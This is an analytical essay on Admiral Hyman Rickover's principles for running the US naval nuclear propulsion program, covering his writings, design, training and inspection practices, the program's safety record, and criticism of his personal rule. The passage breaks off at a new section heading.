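# Rickover's Principles of Technical Discipline in the Nuclear Navy

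## Rickover's program and the principles he set down

Hyman G. Rickover (1900–1986) was the US Navy officer who led the development of nuclear propulsion for ships. For more than three decades, until 1982, he ran Naval Reactors, the office that designs and oversees the Navy's reactor plants. The office belongs to both the Navy and the civilian agency in charge of atomic energy, now the Department of Energy. People in other hazardous industries have long looked to his program for lessons, and some writers now propose it as a model for companies building advanced artificial intelligence.

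Rickover was an immigrant from the Russian empire who entered the Naval Academy in 1918. According to The New York Review of Books, he was the oldest full-time federal employee when President Reagan directed him to retire. His nuclear work began in 1946, when the Navy sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the senior member of a group of five officers and three civilians, by the Naval Submarine League's count. The Manhattan District, which had built the atomic bomb, was planning a reactor there to demonstrate peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), cancelled the project, and Rickover steered the people working on it toward a submarine reactor before anyone in Washington noticed. The submarine USS *Nautilus* put to sea in 1955. Shippingport, the first US commercial nuclear power station, followed in Pennsylvania in 1957.

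Both used a pressurized-water reactor, in which pumps push water through the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In a steam generator, that water turns a separate supply of water into steam. The steam turns turbines, which in a ship drive the propeller and make electricity. Fission needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for weeks.

By law the AEC controlled all atomic work, so the Navy needed its authorization to do any. After about a year of what he called politicking, Rickover became head of both the AEC's Naval Reactors Branch and the Nuclear Power Division in the Navy's Bureau of Ships. One group now acted for both agencies, with shared staff and mixed funds.

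### What he wrote, and for whom

In June 1953 Rickover wrote an editorial for *The Journal of Reactor Science and Engineering*, aimed at people who had to make decisions about atomic power without knowing reactors well. It contrasted academic reactors with practical ones. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, and needs hardly any development, but it is not being built. A practical reactor is being built, and it is late, expensive, heavy and complicated. It also needs enormous effort on problems that look trivial, such as corrosion. The two differ less as machines than in how much anyone has learned about them. Rickover had a stake in this, since he was building practical reactors while others were proposing academic ones to the same officials. But he kept making the point, and in 1979 he told Congress that every proposal he had seen for a smaller, lighter,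 cheaper reactor sacrificed sound engineering.

The text of Rickover's March 16, 1954, lecture to officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey is about how to get a big project through the government and hardly mentions reactor safety. Charles Yang, in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*, transcribed it from papers that Rickover's estate gave to the Naval Academy in 2023. It seems to be the text Rickover prepared rather than a record of what he said, because at one point it has only a note to himself to give an example about Westinghouse and jet engines. Rickover compared the Navy Department to a car with six passengers, each with a brake, that cannot start until all six let go. He explained how to get a "hunting license", meaning a signed paper authorizing the work, and then the money, without which the license is worthless.

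Rickover's justification for his joint post changed over time. In 1954 he defended it on grounds of power and speed. It gave him influence over AEC policy, quick decisions and two budgets to draw on, and he could generally do under one agency's rules what the other's forbade. Twenty-five years later he told Congress that the potential effect of nuclear power on public safety had made a single responsible person necessary from the beginning. Both reasons may well be true, but he gave the safety reason later, to an audience that had come to hear about safety.

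The Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown on March 28, 1979. Eight weeks later, a House subcommittee on energy research asked Rickover to describe his approach. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) was the fullest account of it he had yet given the public. He declined to judge the accident, saying that not all the facts were known, that naval and civilian plants differed significantly, and that there might be lawsuits. But he said the facts already released seemed to reinforce his principles, and he set out three of them under their own headings: technical competence, responsibility and facing the facts. They fill about four pages. Most of the statement, as the Naval Reactors Historical Association notes in its outline of the 1979 testimony, is about training operators. Rickover called training at least as important as any other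 element, so the separate headings do not mean he ranked those three principles above the rest.

In September 1979 Rickover wrote an article for government managers in general. The Office of Personnel Management, newly created by President Carter's civil service reform, had asked him to contribute to the first issue of its magazine, *Management*. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints the whole article, including an author's note in which Rickover called the exercise futile. When a senior officer about to take over a federal agency once asked him for half an hour of advice on running a large organization, Rickover replied that nobody learns to be king in half an hour.

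Rickover's speech "Doing a Job" covers much of the same material for an audience of engineers, with more emphasis on developing people and giving them freedom in their work. He gave it at Columbia University's award ceremony for the Egleston Medal, an engineering prize he had received in 1955. He said in the speech that his organization had no formal job descriptions or organization charts.

Rickover wrote the last text after he retired. General Public Utilities, the owner of Three Mile Island, had asked him to judge whether its nuclear subsidiary was fit to run the undamaged reactor there. He and three former associates interviewed 49 managers and measured the company against seven principles taken from the naval program. *An Assessment of the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management* (Rickover, 1983) concluded that the subsidiary was fit. In 1979 Rickover had stressed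 how much naval and commercial plants differed, but he now held that the principles of safe operation were the same for both.

### Technical competence

Rickover said he made good engineers into managers. He rejected the idea that a trained manager can manage anything, and in the 1979 statement he compared it to believing that the earth is flat.

Rickover argued that a sophisticated technical program succeeds or fails on its details, and that only someone who understands them can tell which ones are dangerous. A manager without that understanding relies on management technique and neglects the details until the program becomes unmanageable. By then the problems are far harder to fix than they were at the start.

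Rickover also argued in the 1954 lecture that a headquarters needs its own technical experts to stay in charge. He cited Leslie Simon, an American colonel who had gone to Germany after the war to study its weapons research. Simon reported that the German Air Force kept people at its headquarters who were as competent as the engineers in industry, and got outstanding aircraft, while the German Army and Navy left the technical side to industry and did worse. Rickover concluded that a headquarters without such people is "at the mercy of the field", paying the bills and approving decisions that others have made.

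The German comparison is weak evidence because it is one man's report on three services with different jobs. The mechanism is believable without it, because a customer who cannot follow a contractor's reasoning has no good way to reject it. In 1983 Rickover was still arguing that a utility should have its own engineers for all but the most specialized work and not rely on consultants.

### Total responsibility

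Rickover used "total responsibility" to mean that one identifiable person answers for an entire program. In 1979 he said that making one person responsible for reactors in the Navy and another in the AEC would not work. Within the AEC, he thought the person responsible for the naval program also had to be responsible for the laboratories working on it. He also opposed dividing the program among five or six admirals, or assigning research, construction, training and operation, and repair to separate people.

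His reason was that when people share responsibility for something, nobody is really responsible for it. He reminded the subcommittee of Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt circle that ran New York City in the 1860s, in which the men stand in a ring and each points his thumb at his neighbor. He also offered a test. If you can't point to the one person responsible when something goes wrong, there never was one. The test can only be applied after a failure, but making one person responsible has to take effect before then. Someone who knows in advance that they can't shift the blame has a reason to check where the parts of the work meet, which nobody does when responsibility is divided.

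Rickover told the subcommittee that such an arrangement was unique in the Department of Defense. He said Congress and the AEC had backed it throughout, but the Navy's support had been inconsistent.

Rickover did not always mean the same thing by "total responsibility." In 1954 he told the Monterey officers that he tried to make each individual feel responsible for everything the organization did, which sounds rather like the shared responsibility he later attacked. The two views are compatible only because, in the same lecture, he described giving each project to one officer who answered to him for all of it. *Nautilus*, the submarine *Seawolf* and the civilian power station each had such an officer. The 1983 assessment uses the phrase more broadly and does not include a single named person in its definition. It says "total responsibility" means that managers treat training, maintenance,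 technical support, radiation control and quality control as parts of one thing and bring them together in operating decisions.

### Facing the facts

Rickover's third principle was to resist the human inclination to hope that things will work out despite evidence, or even a suspicion, that they won't. He thought this sounded obvious but was hard to do, especially for the people most committed to a project. Someone who has worked on a project for years and feels personally responsible for it becomes possessive about it, he explained, and then finds it hard to admit that what looked right was wrong.

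His remedy was to make the change "brutally", accepting the cost and the delay. The person in charge must do this personally, in front of everyone, and demand the same of subordinates. Rickover said he had several times stopped work to have equipment redesigned or rebuilt, but he gave no examples in that passage. In the *Management* article he went further, saying that the manager must be ready, figuratively, to kill his own child.

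This is in tension with total responsibility. Rickover wanted one person to feel that the whole program was his own, but he also observed that this feeling distorts a person's judgment. The *Management* article opens with the rule that a person must feel he owns his job. Under the closing rule, on facing the facts, Rickover wrote that the manager is a trustee for the government and "not the owner".

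By 1983, Rickover and his team had added a point about subordinates. A problem cannot be solved until it reaches a level of the organization that can deal with it, but people tend to play problems down, especially when whoever reports one may be blamed. This is a second difficulty for a system built on knowing whom to blame. It also means that facing the facts takes more than a boss's personal example, because a boss cannot face problems he never hears about. In the assessment, Rickover's team therefore looked for regular written reports of problems and for ways to reach senior management without going through the station manager.

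### What the nine rules add

The nine headings in *Management* are ownership, responsibility, attention to detail, priorities, knowing what is going on, hard work, checking up, formality and facing the facts. Responsibility and facing the facts are little changed from the May testimony. Technical competence no longer has its own heading. Rickover covers it in the introduction, where he attacks managers who know nothing of the work they manage, and again under attention to detail. The advice on priorities and hard work is the sort found in any book on management, and Rickover expected readers to find his thoughts "prosaic".

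To encourage ownership, Rickover wanted people to expect to stay in a job indefinitely. A manager who sees the job as a stepping stone will not consider consequences that arrive after he has left, and his subordinates will notice and stop caring too. Rickover had kept people in their jobs for long periods from early on. The project officers of 1954 served four, five or seven years, when the usual Navy tour was two or three. By 1979, about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than twenty years.

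Under "checking up", Rickover asked for an independent source to examine his own work, since dedicated people make mistakes and many people are less than dedicated. Of the nine rules, this comes closest to addressing the problem of the possessive manager, because one person remains responsible for the work while someone with no attachment to it reviews it. Rickover did not say how far up the checking should go, or who could overrule the person at the top. He had sounded much less keen on checking in 1954, when he told the officers that three men checking the work of one was "systematic strangulation".

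Formality means putting decisions and their reasons in writing. People leave and take their knowledge with them, and Rickover valued being able to find out years later why somebody had done something. In 1954 he had boasted of complete informality with the laboratories and of settling nearly everything by long-distance telephone, with letters to follow. He had also called rules a substitute for rational thought and said that no rule book could govern a development program. In 1979, by contrast, his operators had to strictly follow detailed written procedures.

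A change in Rickover's task explains this better than a change of mind, and I think most readers of the two texts would agree. In 1954 he had a single submarine nearly ready for sea and was working at the limit of what anyone knew. By May 1979 he was responsible for 153 reactors, and a crew at sea is not supposed to invent anything. Anyone who borrows from Rickover has to ask which of these situations they are in.

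### The admiral who wanted one procedure

Before naming any principles to the House subcommittee, Rickover warned its members about lists of principles. He said people were always asking how he ran his program and were disappointed to learn that there was no gimmick. He explained that a successful program works as an integrated whole in which every element depends on the others.

Rickover illustrated this with an admiral whose conventionally powered ships were having serious engineering trouble. The admiral asked for a copy of one procedure, which Naval Reactors used to identify equipment that was not working properly. He believed it would solve his problem, but it did not. Rickover concluded that the admiral had no understanding of the problem and wanted a checklist that would make it go away. Later in the statement, Rickover told the members that they could not keep the pieces they liked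 and discard the ones that were "too hard". He repeated the warning almost word for word in the preface to the 1983 assessment.

The story is plausible, since a procedure for finding faults is of little use if nobody can interpret the findings or has the authority to stop the ship. But it is one anecdote, and it makes the teller's own program look good. The general claim is very hard to test, because anyone can blame an imitator's failure on a missing element. The claim also doesn't show that every element contributed, since an integrated program may contain parts that do nothing, and Rickover never tried removing one.

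### Misdated and unsourced texts

Much of what circulates under Rickover's name comes from secondhand copies. For example, many websites date his speech "Doing a Job" to 1982, including GovLeaders, whose excerpt is the version most people copy. The Naval Reactors Historical Association gives the date as November 5, 1982, but cites the Columbia University *Record* of November 20, 1981, almost a year earlier. *Significant Rickover Testimony and Speeches*, a volume prepared for Congress's Joint Economic Committee in 1982, covers 1953 to 1981 and dates the speech to November 5, 1981. That date is almost certainly right, and it means Rickover was still running the program when he spoke.

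One quotation attributed to Rickover has not been traced to its original source. It begins "Responsibility is a unique concept" and says that one may share or delegate responsibility without getting rid of any of it. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the Idaho reactor site, prints it as Rickover's, as does Paradies (2024), on a company web page of quotations, with "man" where the Idaho version has "person". The quotation's last sentence, about pointing a finger at whoever is responsible, is nearly identical to one in the 1979 testimony, but the rest is not in that testimony, the 1954 lecture or the *Management* article. Rickover's appearances before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy are an obvious place to look, since the 1982 volume leaves them out.

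The 1954 lecture does contain another favorite, the advice to sit down before the facts with an open mind and follow nature into whatever abyss it leads. Rickover adapted it from an 1860 letter by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, which has nearly the same words.

The "seven rules" probably come from the 1983 assessment, though the wording is not Rickover's. *Admiral Rickover's 7 Rules* (Paradies, 2022) lists them without a source, but they match the assessment's seven principles one for one and in the same order.

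| Rickover, 1983 | The circulating rule, condensed from Paradies |
| --- | --- |
| Require rising standards of adequacy | Quality should keep rising, well past any minimum |
| Be technically self-sufficient | Complex systems need highly capable people |
| Face facts | Supervisors face bad news and pass problems up to where someone can fix them |
| Respect even small amounts of radiation | Respect the dangers of your own job |
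| Require relentless training | Train constantly and rigorously |
| Require adherence to the concept of total responsibility | Repair, quality control and technical support must fit together |
| Develop the capacity to learn from experience | Be able and willing to learn from past mistakes |

The rewriting made the list usable outside nuclear power but lost some of its original meaning. Technical self-sufficiency required an organization to employ its own experts and stop depending on contractors. In the popular version it has become a preference for capable people, which nobody would dispute. The sixth rule has changed the most. It follows the 1983 definition of total responsibility fairly closely, but it omits the phrase itself and any hint that Rickover wanted a single person to answer for the whole program.

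## How the principles were applied, and the safety record that followed

Rickover used most of his 1979 statement to Congress to describe how his engineers designed a plant, how a sailor learned to run one, and who checked the results.

### Design

Rickover wanted safety margins in the basic design. He argued that without them, engineers add equipment later to compensate, and the extra complexity makes the plant less reliable. A warship's reactor must also meet greater demands than a power station's. It has to survive battle shock and change power quickly, and there is no grid to carry the load if it stops.

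Rickover cooled his reactors with highly purified ordinary water. Industry already knew how water behaves, and the radioactivity it picks up in a reactor is short-lived. One of the main products, nitrogen-16, loses half its activity every seven seconds, according to Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*. The longer-lasting radioactivity comes from metal that corrodes or wears off the pipes and becomes radioactive in the core. Most of it is from cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.3 years, and this is one reason corrosion mattered so much to Rickover. The submarine *Seawolf* first went to sea with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but he had it replaced with a water-cooled one after leaks in the steam plant.

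Rickover required engineers to design for the worst credible circumstances and rejected the statistical approach of designing for average or probable ones. Someone still has to decide which circumstances are credible, so the rule protects against one they ruled out or missed only if the general margins happen to cover it. Engineers also had to build in redundancy so that one failed component would neither damage the reactor nor shut down the plant.

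The plant also had to withstand expected changes without immediate action by the operator. A pressurized-water reactor does much of this by itself. Its water slows neutrons, and the chain reaction depends on slow ones. If the water gets hotter, it expands and slows fewer of them, so the reaction weakens. Rickover could therefore keep automatic controls to a minimum and rely on people, so the design depended on their training.

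Before a new type of plant went to sea, a land-based prototype of the same design went through the changes in power and temperature that the ship's plant would meet. Because a submarine crew lives beside its reactor and cannot leave, the program aimed to prevent accidents and to depend as little as possible on equipment for coping with them. The Idaho National Laboratory history contrasts this with the AEC's approach to its test reactors, which relied on a remote site and engineered safeguards to limit the consequences of an accident.

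Rickover's best example of the trade-off in keeping a margin is radiation shielding. People often pressed him to cut it so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He told the subcommittee that taking 100 tons of shielding off a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but would raise the crew's exposure to ten times the current level. Ship operators received an average of 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in 1978, so the lighter ship would have given them about one rem a year. Rickover refused the change even though that dose was within the program's annual limit of five rem.

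However, the example doesn't establish how much shielding is enough. If one layer cuts exposure tenfold, a second like it would cut the remaining exposure roughly tenfold again and add another 2 percent to the ship's weight. Rickover's standard was exposure as low as he could "reasonably obtain", and he decided what was reasonable. The 100 tons also look small next to the weight of the whole ship, but a designer looking for room for weapons might have compared them with something else.

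### Training on a live reactor

New operators trained for a year before joining a ship. They spent the first six months at Nuclear Power School in Orlando, Florida, with about 700 hours of classes in subjects such as reactor physics, heat transfer and chemistry. Officers worked up to graduate level and enlisted students at undergraduate level. Exams had no multiple-choice or true-false questions. Students wrote essays and definitions or did calculations, so they had to produce answers themselves, as an operator must when faced with unfamiliar readings. They had a test about every ten days and a four-hour exam at the end.

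The students then spent 26 weeks at one of eight prototypes. After five weeks of classes on that plant, they traced its systems through the hull hand over hand, sketched them from memory and explained them to an instructor. They covered about 60 systems, spending roughly four hours on each. From about the ninth week they also stood watches, running a station for a shift while an instructor asked what each step was for and what would happen without it. At one prototype an officer had to stand about 180 hours of these watches, 70 percent of them at stations other than the supervisor's post he was training for.

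To qualify, an officer had to pass a watch graded by three people, an eight-hour written exam and an oral board. Any one of the graders or board members could fail him. By the end, a student had about a thousand signatures from instructors. The principle of total responsibility applied here too, because the plant manager passed a student only if he was willing to answer for the reactor's safety with that student in charge of a watch. Even after careful selection, about 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted students failed academically during the year.

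Rickover insisted that all this training happen on a working reactor. When a novice makes a mistake on a simulator, he said, the instructor moves the switch back and carries on, so the novice learns to expect no consequences. On a submerged submarine, the same mistake could shut down the reactor with an enemy nearby. He was also suspicious of the companies that wanted to sell him simulators.

There was also a technical reason for his choice. The Idaho National Laboratory history says that computers able to imitate a plant in real time, including its failures, did not exist then. They do now. The argument about consequences is still a good one, but Rickover's own account weakens it. At the prototypes, an instructor watched every move and stopped students who were starting to make a mistake, so they too were protected from most consequences. A live plant also cannot safely show the worst failures,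 so Rickover's instructors simulated the symptoms. A good simulator is better for practicing a disaster, though students learn respect for the machine better on a live reactor. His objection to simulators was strongest for people who had never run a plant.

The Navy still trains on live reactors. It had three moored training ships in operation at the end of 2025, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). That number doesn't show how much simulator training the Navy now does alongside them.

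### Who checked the work

During manufacture, independent inspectors checked equipment at many points and signed to confirm that each step was correct. Aboard ship, crews continued to practice handling equipment failures and emergencies in casualty drills. The engineer officer wrote a guide for each drill, the captain approved it, and monitors stood by to stop anything dangerous. Some drills were unannounced. Monitors corrected serious errors on the spot because Rickover thought a badly run drill taught people to do the wrong thing. The monitors met immediately afterward to review the drill. Operators had to requalify every two years, no matter how often they stood watch.

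Captains wrote to Rickover periodically about problems with their plants and the training they had given. His field offices, some contractor managers and the senior naval officers at the prototypes wrote every week. He could compare several accounts of the same place, so bad news was more likely to reach him. He also personally authorized the first startup of every new reactor core.

Other checks came from outside Rickover's office. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, set up examining boards under the Atlantic and Pacific fleet commanders. By 1979 the boards were conducting more than 180 examinations a year of ships and support facilities, each lasting two to five days. The examiners were independent of Rickover's staff, but they were nuclear-trained officers who had come up through his program.

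The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviewed the safety of the ships. Rickover said these reviews were in addition to his own office's review and approval. He did not say that either body could keep a ship in port. The signatures prove only that someone signed, and the Navy has since had cases of falsified records.

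### The official record

In May 1979 Rickover told Congress that there had been no accident involving a naval reactor, and no release of radioactivity with a significant effect on the environment, since the *Nautilus* prototype first ran in 1953. In *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026), Brandon Williams wrote that no American vessel has ever had a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. Williams is a former submarine officer and heads the Energy Department agency that supports the naval program.

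Rickover's claim covered every naval reactor, including the prototypes on land, while Williams's covers vessels. Williams's wording can also be read as ruling out only accidents that did harm. Neither man defined "accident". The most recent total of reactor-years comes from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the official name for Naval Reactors and the laboratories, shipyards and schools it directs.

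| Measure | Rickover's 1979 statement | Latest figure | Source of the latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactors | 153, including Shippingport (May 1979) | 97 (December 2024) | Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program |
| Reactor-years | Over 1,800 (May 1979) | Over 7,600 (December 2024) | Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program |
| Miles on nuclear power | Over 40 million (May 1979) | Over 179 million (July 2026) | Williams |
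| Total radiation exposure, against the 1966 peak | About a quarter (1978) | About 2 percent (2025) | Mueller and colleagues |
| Average exposure, shipyard workers | 0.25 rem (1978) | 0.009 rem (2025) | Mueller and colleagues |
| Average exposure, ship operators (2025: whole fleet) | 0.1 rem (1978) | 0.006 rem (2025) | Mueller and colleagues |
| Long-lived gamma radioactivity discharged within 12 miles of shore | Under 0.002 curie (1978) | Under 0.002 curie (2025) | Mueller and colleagues |

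The exposure figures are better evidence of everyday discipline than the absence of accidents, because they come from measurements of thousands of people every year. Total exposure fell to about 2 percent of its 1966 level, even though the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul, the work that exposes shipyard workers to radiation. Nobody in the program has received more than two rem in a year since 1979. But the figures don't show how much of this is due to discipline and how much to better engineering, such as longer-lived cores that need fewer refuelings.

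The discharge figure leaves out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Mueller and colleagues report tritium separately as less than 200 curies a year, up to 100,000 times the discharge figure, with nearly all of it released more than 12 miles from shore. Tritium is far less dangerous per curie, and safety standards allow 100 times as much of it as of cobalt-60. Ships also release up to 0.4 curie a year of the long-lived gamma radioactivity in the open ocean.

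### What zero accidents can prove

If reactor accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, r, per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT). The 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

For the 1,800 reactor-years accumulated by 1979, the bound is 3/1,800, or one accident per 600 reactor-years. With 153 reactors running, that rate would mean an accident somewhere in the program about every four years. The perfect record Rickover presented to Congress could not, by itself, rule out an unacceptably high accident rate.

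The evidence is much better now. With 7,600 reactor-years, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year, or one accident in 26 years for 97 reactors. The added years also test the pessimistic reading of 1979. If the true rate had been 1 in 600, the chance of no accident in roughly 5,800 more reactor-years would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower, but operating experience alone would take a long time to show it. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take a total of 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which the present fleet would need about 230 more years to reach. Until then, anyone who believes the rate is already that low has to rely on the design and the practices.

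The calculation also assumes that the definition of an accident stays the same throughout, and that the Navy notices and reports every one. If the official count treats a year in which a reactor sits shut down in port like a year at sea, the calculation does too. The most doubtful assumption is that the accident rate is constant, because modern submarine reactors differ from the prototypes of the 1950s, and those in the future fleet will differ again. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program figures give the *Virginia*-class submarines a planned life of 33 years without refueling, but the first entered service in 2004, so none of their plants has yet run to the end of that life.

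### Thresher and Scorpion

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. USS *Thresher* sank off New England on April 10, 1963, in 8,500 feet of water, with 129 people aboard. USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99 aboard. Neither counts as a reactor accident in the official record.

That is debatable for *Thresher*. The Navy's court of inquiry thought it most likely that a seawater pipe failed in the engine room and the water reached electrical circuits, cutting the ship's power. In the usual reconstruction, the reactor shut down automatically, and the submarine could then neither drive itself to the surface nor empty its ballast tanks fast enough. This is an inference, because no one survived. Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustic analyst, later argued from sound recordings that an electrical failure stopped the reactor before any flooding.

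On either account, the reactor's protections may have worked while the ship was lost for lack of propulsion. Naval Reactors afterward changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster. Rickover told Congress that the cause lay in how the Navy designed, built and inspected ships, and he had a point, since his program was not responsible for the seawater piping. But "total responsibility" covered only the propulsion plant, so a ship could sink without counting against his program's safety record. If *Thresher* counted as one accident, the upper bound on the accident rate, based on 7,600 reactor-years, would rise from 1 in 2,500 reactor-years to about 1 in 1,600.

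We can learn less from the loss of *Scorpion*, because its court of inquiry could not establish a cause. The fuel seems to have stayed intact at both wrecks. Mueller and colleagues report that surveys up to 1998 found no sign of radioactivity from the fuel. The sediment did contain low levels of cobalt-60 from the coolant systems, at less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity there. Both sinkings would therefore meet a definition that counted any escape of a reactor's radioactivity.

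### Leaks, claims and secrecy

The claim also doesn't cover smaller leaks. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including in Japanese ports. It estimated the total at less than a millionth of a curie, a trivial amount. The long delay in noticing the leak is more notable, because the program was built on catching small problems.

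Mueller and colleagues explain that the program widened its definition of a "radiological incident" to include lesser failings whenever radiation control improved. This makes sense for keeping people alert, but incident counts therefore don't show a trend. They point instead to a threshold set outside the program that has barely changed, a dose of 10 rem or more to one person, which requires a formal accident investigation. No event in the program has ever reached that threshold.

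People still dispute whether the radiation has harmed anyone. The program assumes that any exposure may carry some risk. All but one of the mortality studies in which the Navy took part found no link between these low doses and cancer deaths, and the exception found a slight rise in leukemia. The table of injury claims in the 2026 exposure report lists 73 awards, all of which the Navy considers unjustified. Since 2023 the table has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which granted 128 in 2025 alone. Those awards are poor evidence of harm, because the department considers factors besides dose and 89 percent of the claims involved lifetime doses under one rem. Leaving them out still makes the table less useful to readers judging for themselves.

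On land, Naval Reactors must clean up contaminated soil and retired facilities at sites owned by the Energy Department, where workers have been demolishing the *Nautilus* prototype, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Naval Reactors puts the liability at $6.5 billion for four sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). Any old reactor must eventually be dismantled, so this sum isn't evidence of an accident, but a claim about vessels doesn't account for it.

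Much of the record comes from the Navy, and the designs are secret, but outsiders have examined parts of the record. The Environmental Protection Agency's harbor surveys agreed with the Navy's. In 1983 federal occupational-health researchers judged unreported accidents at the Portsmouth shipyard extremely unlikely, and in 1991 congressional auditors found that the program's laboratories were recording exposures accurately. These findings make a hidden meltdown hard to believe, but harbor surveys would not detect near misses, which leave no contamination there.

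### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet navy's reactor accidents show what could happen without such discipline. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant. It had no backup cooling system, so the crew improvised one, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. In 1968 fuel failed in a liquid-metal-cooled reactor on K-27, and nine died. In 1985 a refueling error on K-431 set off a runaway chain reaction and an explosion that killed ten. Soviet authorities kept such accidents secret for years.

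Some of this looks like the opposite of what Rickover required, especially the missing backup on K-19. But the two navies also differed in many other ways. The Soviets were racing to catch up, and they had different reactor designs, weaker quality control in their factories and many short-term conscripts. A country with more money and better industry might have avoided most of these deaths even under an ordinary admiral. Britain would be a closer comparison, but its first nuclear submarine had an American reactor, so its record partly reflects Rickover's work too.

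## Criticism of Rickover's personal rule

People who dealt with Rickover found him unusual for an admiral, and many disliked him. Most of those who left accounts of him also had something to gain or a grudge against him.

### The witnesses

Rickover's naval superiors saw the fights over money and ships but little of the daily work inside Naval Reactors. Elmo Zumwalt, the Chief of Naval Operations from 1970 to 1974, said that the Navy's enemies were first the Soviet Union and second Rickover, according to The New York Review of Books. Zumwalt wanted a larger number of cheaper ships, which competed with Rickover's nuclear ships for the same budget. Zumwalt's 1976 memoir, *On Watch*, is heavily documented, but Kirkus Reviews called it "self-justifying". John Lehman, who became Secretary of the Navy in 1981, could order an investigation and read the Navy's files, but he had also pushed Rickover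 into retirement.

Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen wrote the biography *Rickover: Controversy and Genius* (1982) without Rickover's help and under threat of a lawsuit. In *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, Paul Schratz (1983) praised the book as balanced but thought Rickover's hostility had made Polmar and Allen rely too much on congressional testimony and on interviews with "the bitter and worshipful".

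Francis Duncan, a government historian, worked in Rickover's office while researching *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). He read the files, watched Rickover argue with engineers and interview midshipmen, and decided that Rickover was a great man. Rickover agreed not to see the manuscript until it was finished, and he died before then. But he had asked for a history of the program, and he put operational matters and the details of current disputes off limits.

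The harshest criticism of Rickover in Duncan's book is in the foreword by Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain. It is harder to dismiss than Zumwalt's because Beach admired Rickover. Beach had risked his superiors' displeasure to help him in the 1940s and thought no one else could have done the job so well, but he also called Rickover a tyrant who took no account of his own failing powers.

Former staff knew the program's work best, but many owed their careers to it and so had reason to defend Rickover. Rejected candidates had reason to criticize him, and they had seen him only briefly, in distressing circumstances.

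### The interviews

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to enter the program. A former deputy manager, who handled the paperwork from 1960 to 1963, described the process in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three senior staff members first met the candidate and each wrote an assessment, and Rickover did not let them compare notes until they had finished. They looked for intelligence, hard work, some technical bent and commitment to the Navy. Rickover then met the candidate with another officer in the room, to guard against self-serving stories from those he turned down.

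Stories spread about how Rickover treated candidates in interviews. Schratz mentions verbal abuse and banishment to a broom closet. The New York Review of Books repeats Polmar and Allen's account of a candidate whom Rickover rejected as soon as he learned that the man's father was an enemy. A former chief of naval personnel said young officers had told him after their interviews that they no longer wanted to stay in the Navy. The first-hand accounts in *Rickover Recollections* differ. Captain William Toti describes watching the rage build, while another man recalls Rickover smiling at times and thinks he was part of the admiral's amusement for the day.

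Rickover defended the interviews to Congress in 1979. Senior officers had long urged him to set an academic standard instead and let the training course weed out weak candidates. He replied that college grades had lost their meaning over the previous fifteen years, and that it was wasteful to train someone he could predict would fail. His more basic reason was that a candidate might have fine grades and pass the course, yet be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. Rickover would not accept an officer unless he was personally convinced that the man could learn to do it responsibly.

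This is a good argument for interviewing people, but it doesn't explain why Rickover had to humiliate them. The deputy manager's best examples involve ordinary questions. Rickover learned that an officer whom three interviewers had approved for his dedication to the Navy was spending his weekends selling stocks in Boston. In another case, the staff found that a man proposed as second-in-command of the carrier *Enterprise* had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge watch. His performance reports were uniformly outstanding, but the officer who wrote one of them admitted that he had hardly observed the man and hadn't wanted to spoil his record.

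The deputy manager thought the discomfort tested whether a candidate could stay calm, answer candidly and hold to his convictions. That is plausible, because a reactor emergency is also frightening, but he offered no evidence that staying calm in Rickover's office predicted staying calm at sea.

The only figure for how well the interviews worked comes from Rickover himself. In the 1954 lecture that Yang transcribed, he said that about 60 percent of the officers he chose made good, and that 20 percent would be very good in industry. He did not define "made good", and he could not know how the men he rejected would have done. Beach thought the rejected men were as able as those Rickover chose. Rickover usually followed his staff's consensus when it was favorable, so his own interview probably changed few of those decisions.

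A submariner whom Rickover turned down after an interview could expect never to command a nuclear submarine, though Rickover himself was an engineer who had never commanded a submarine. By 1980 the nuclear program was so short of volunteers that the Navy drafted Annapolis graduates into it. Schratz quotes a retention rate of about 33 percent for nuclear-qualified submarine officers in 1981, the worst of any group of naval officers. The interviews can't be the only cause of the low retention, since only 122 of the Navy's 1,500 posts for nuclear specialists were ashore.

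### Fear and argument

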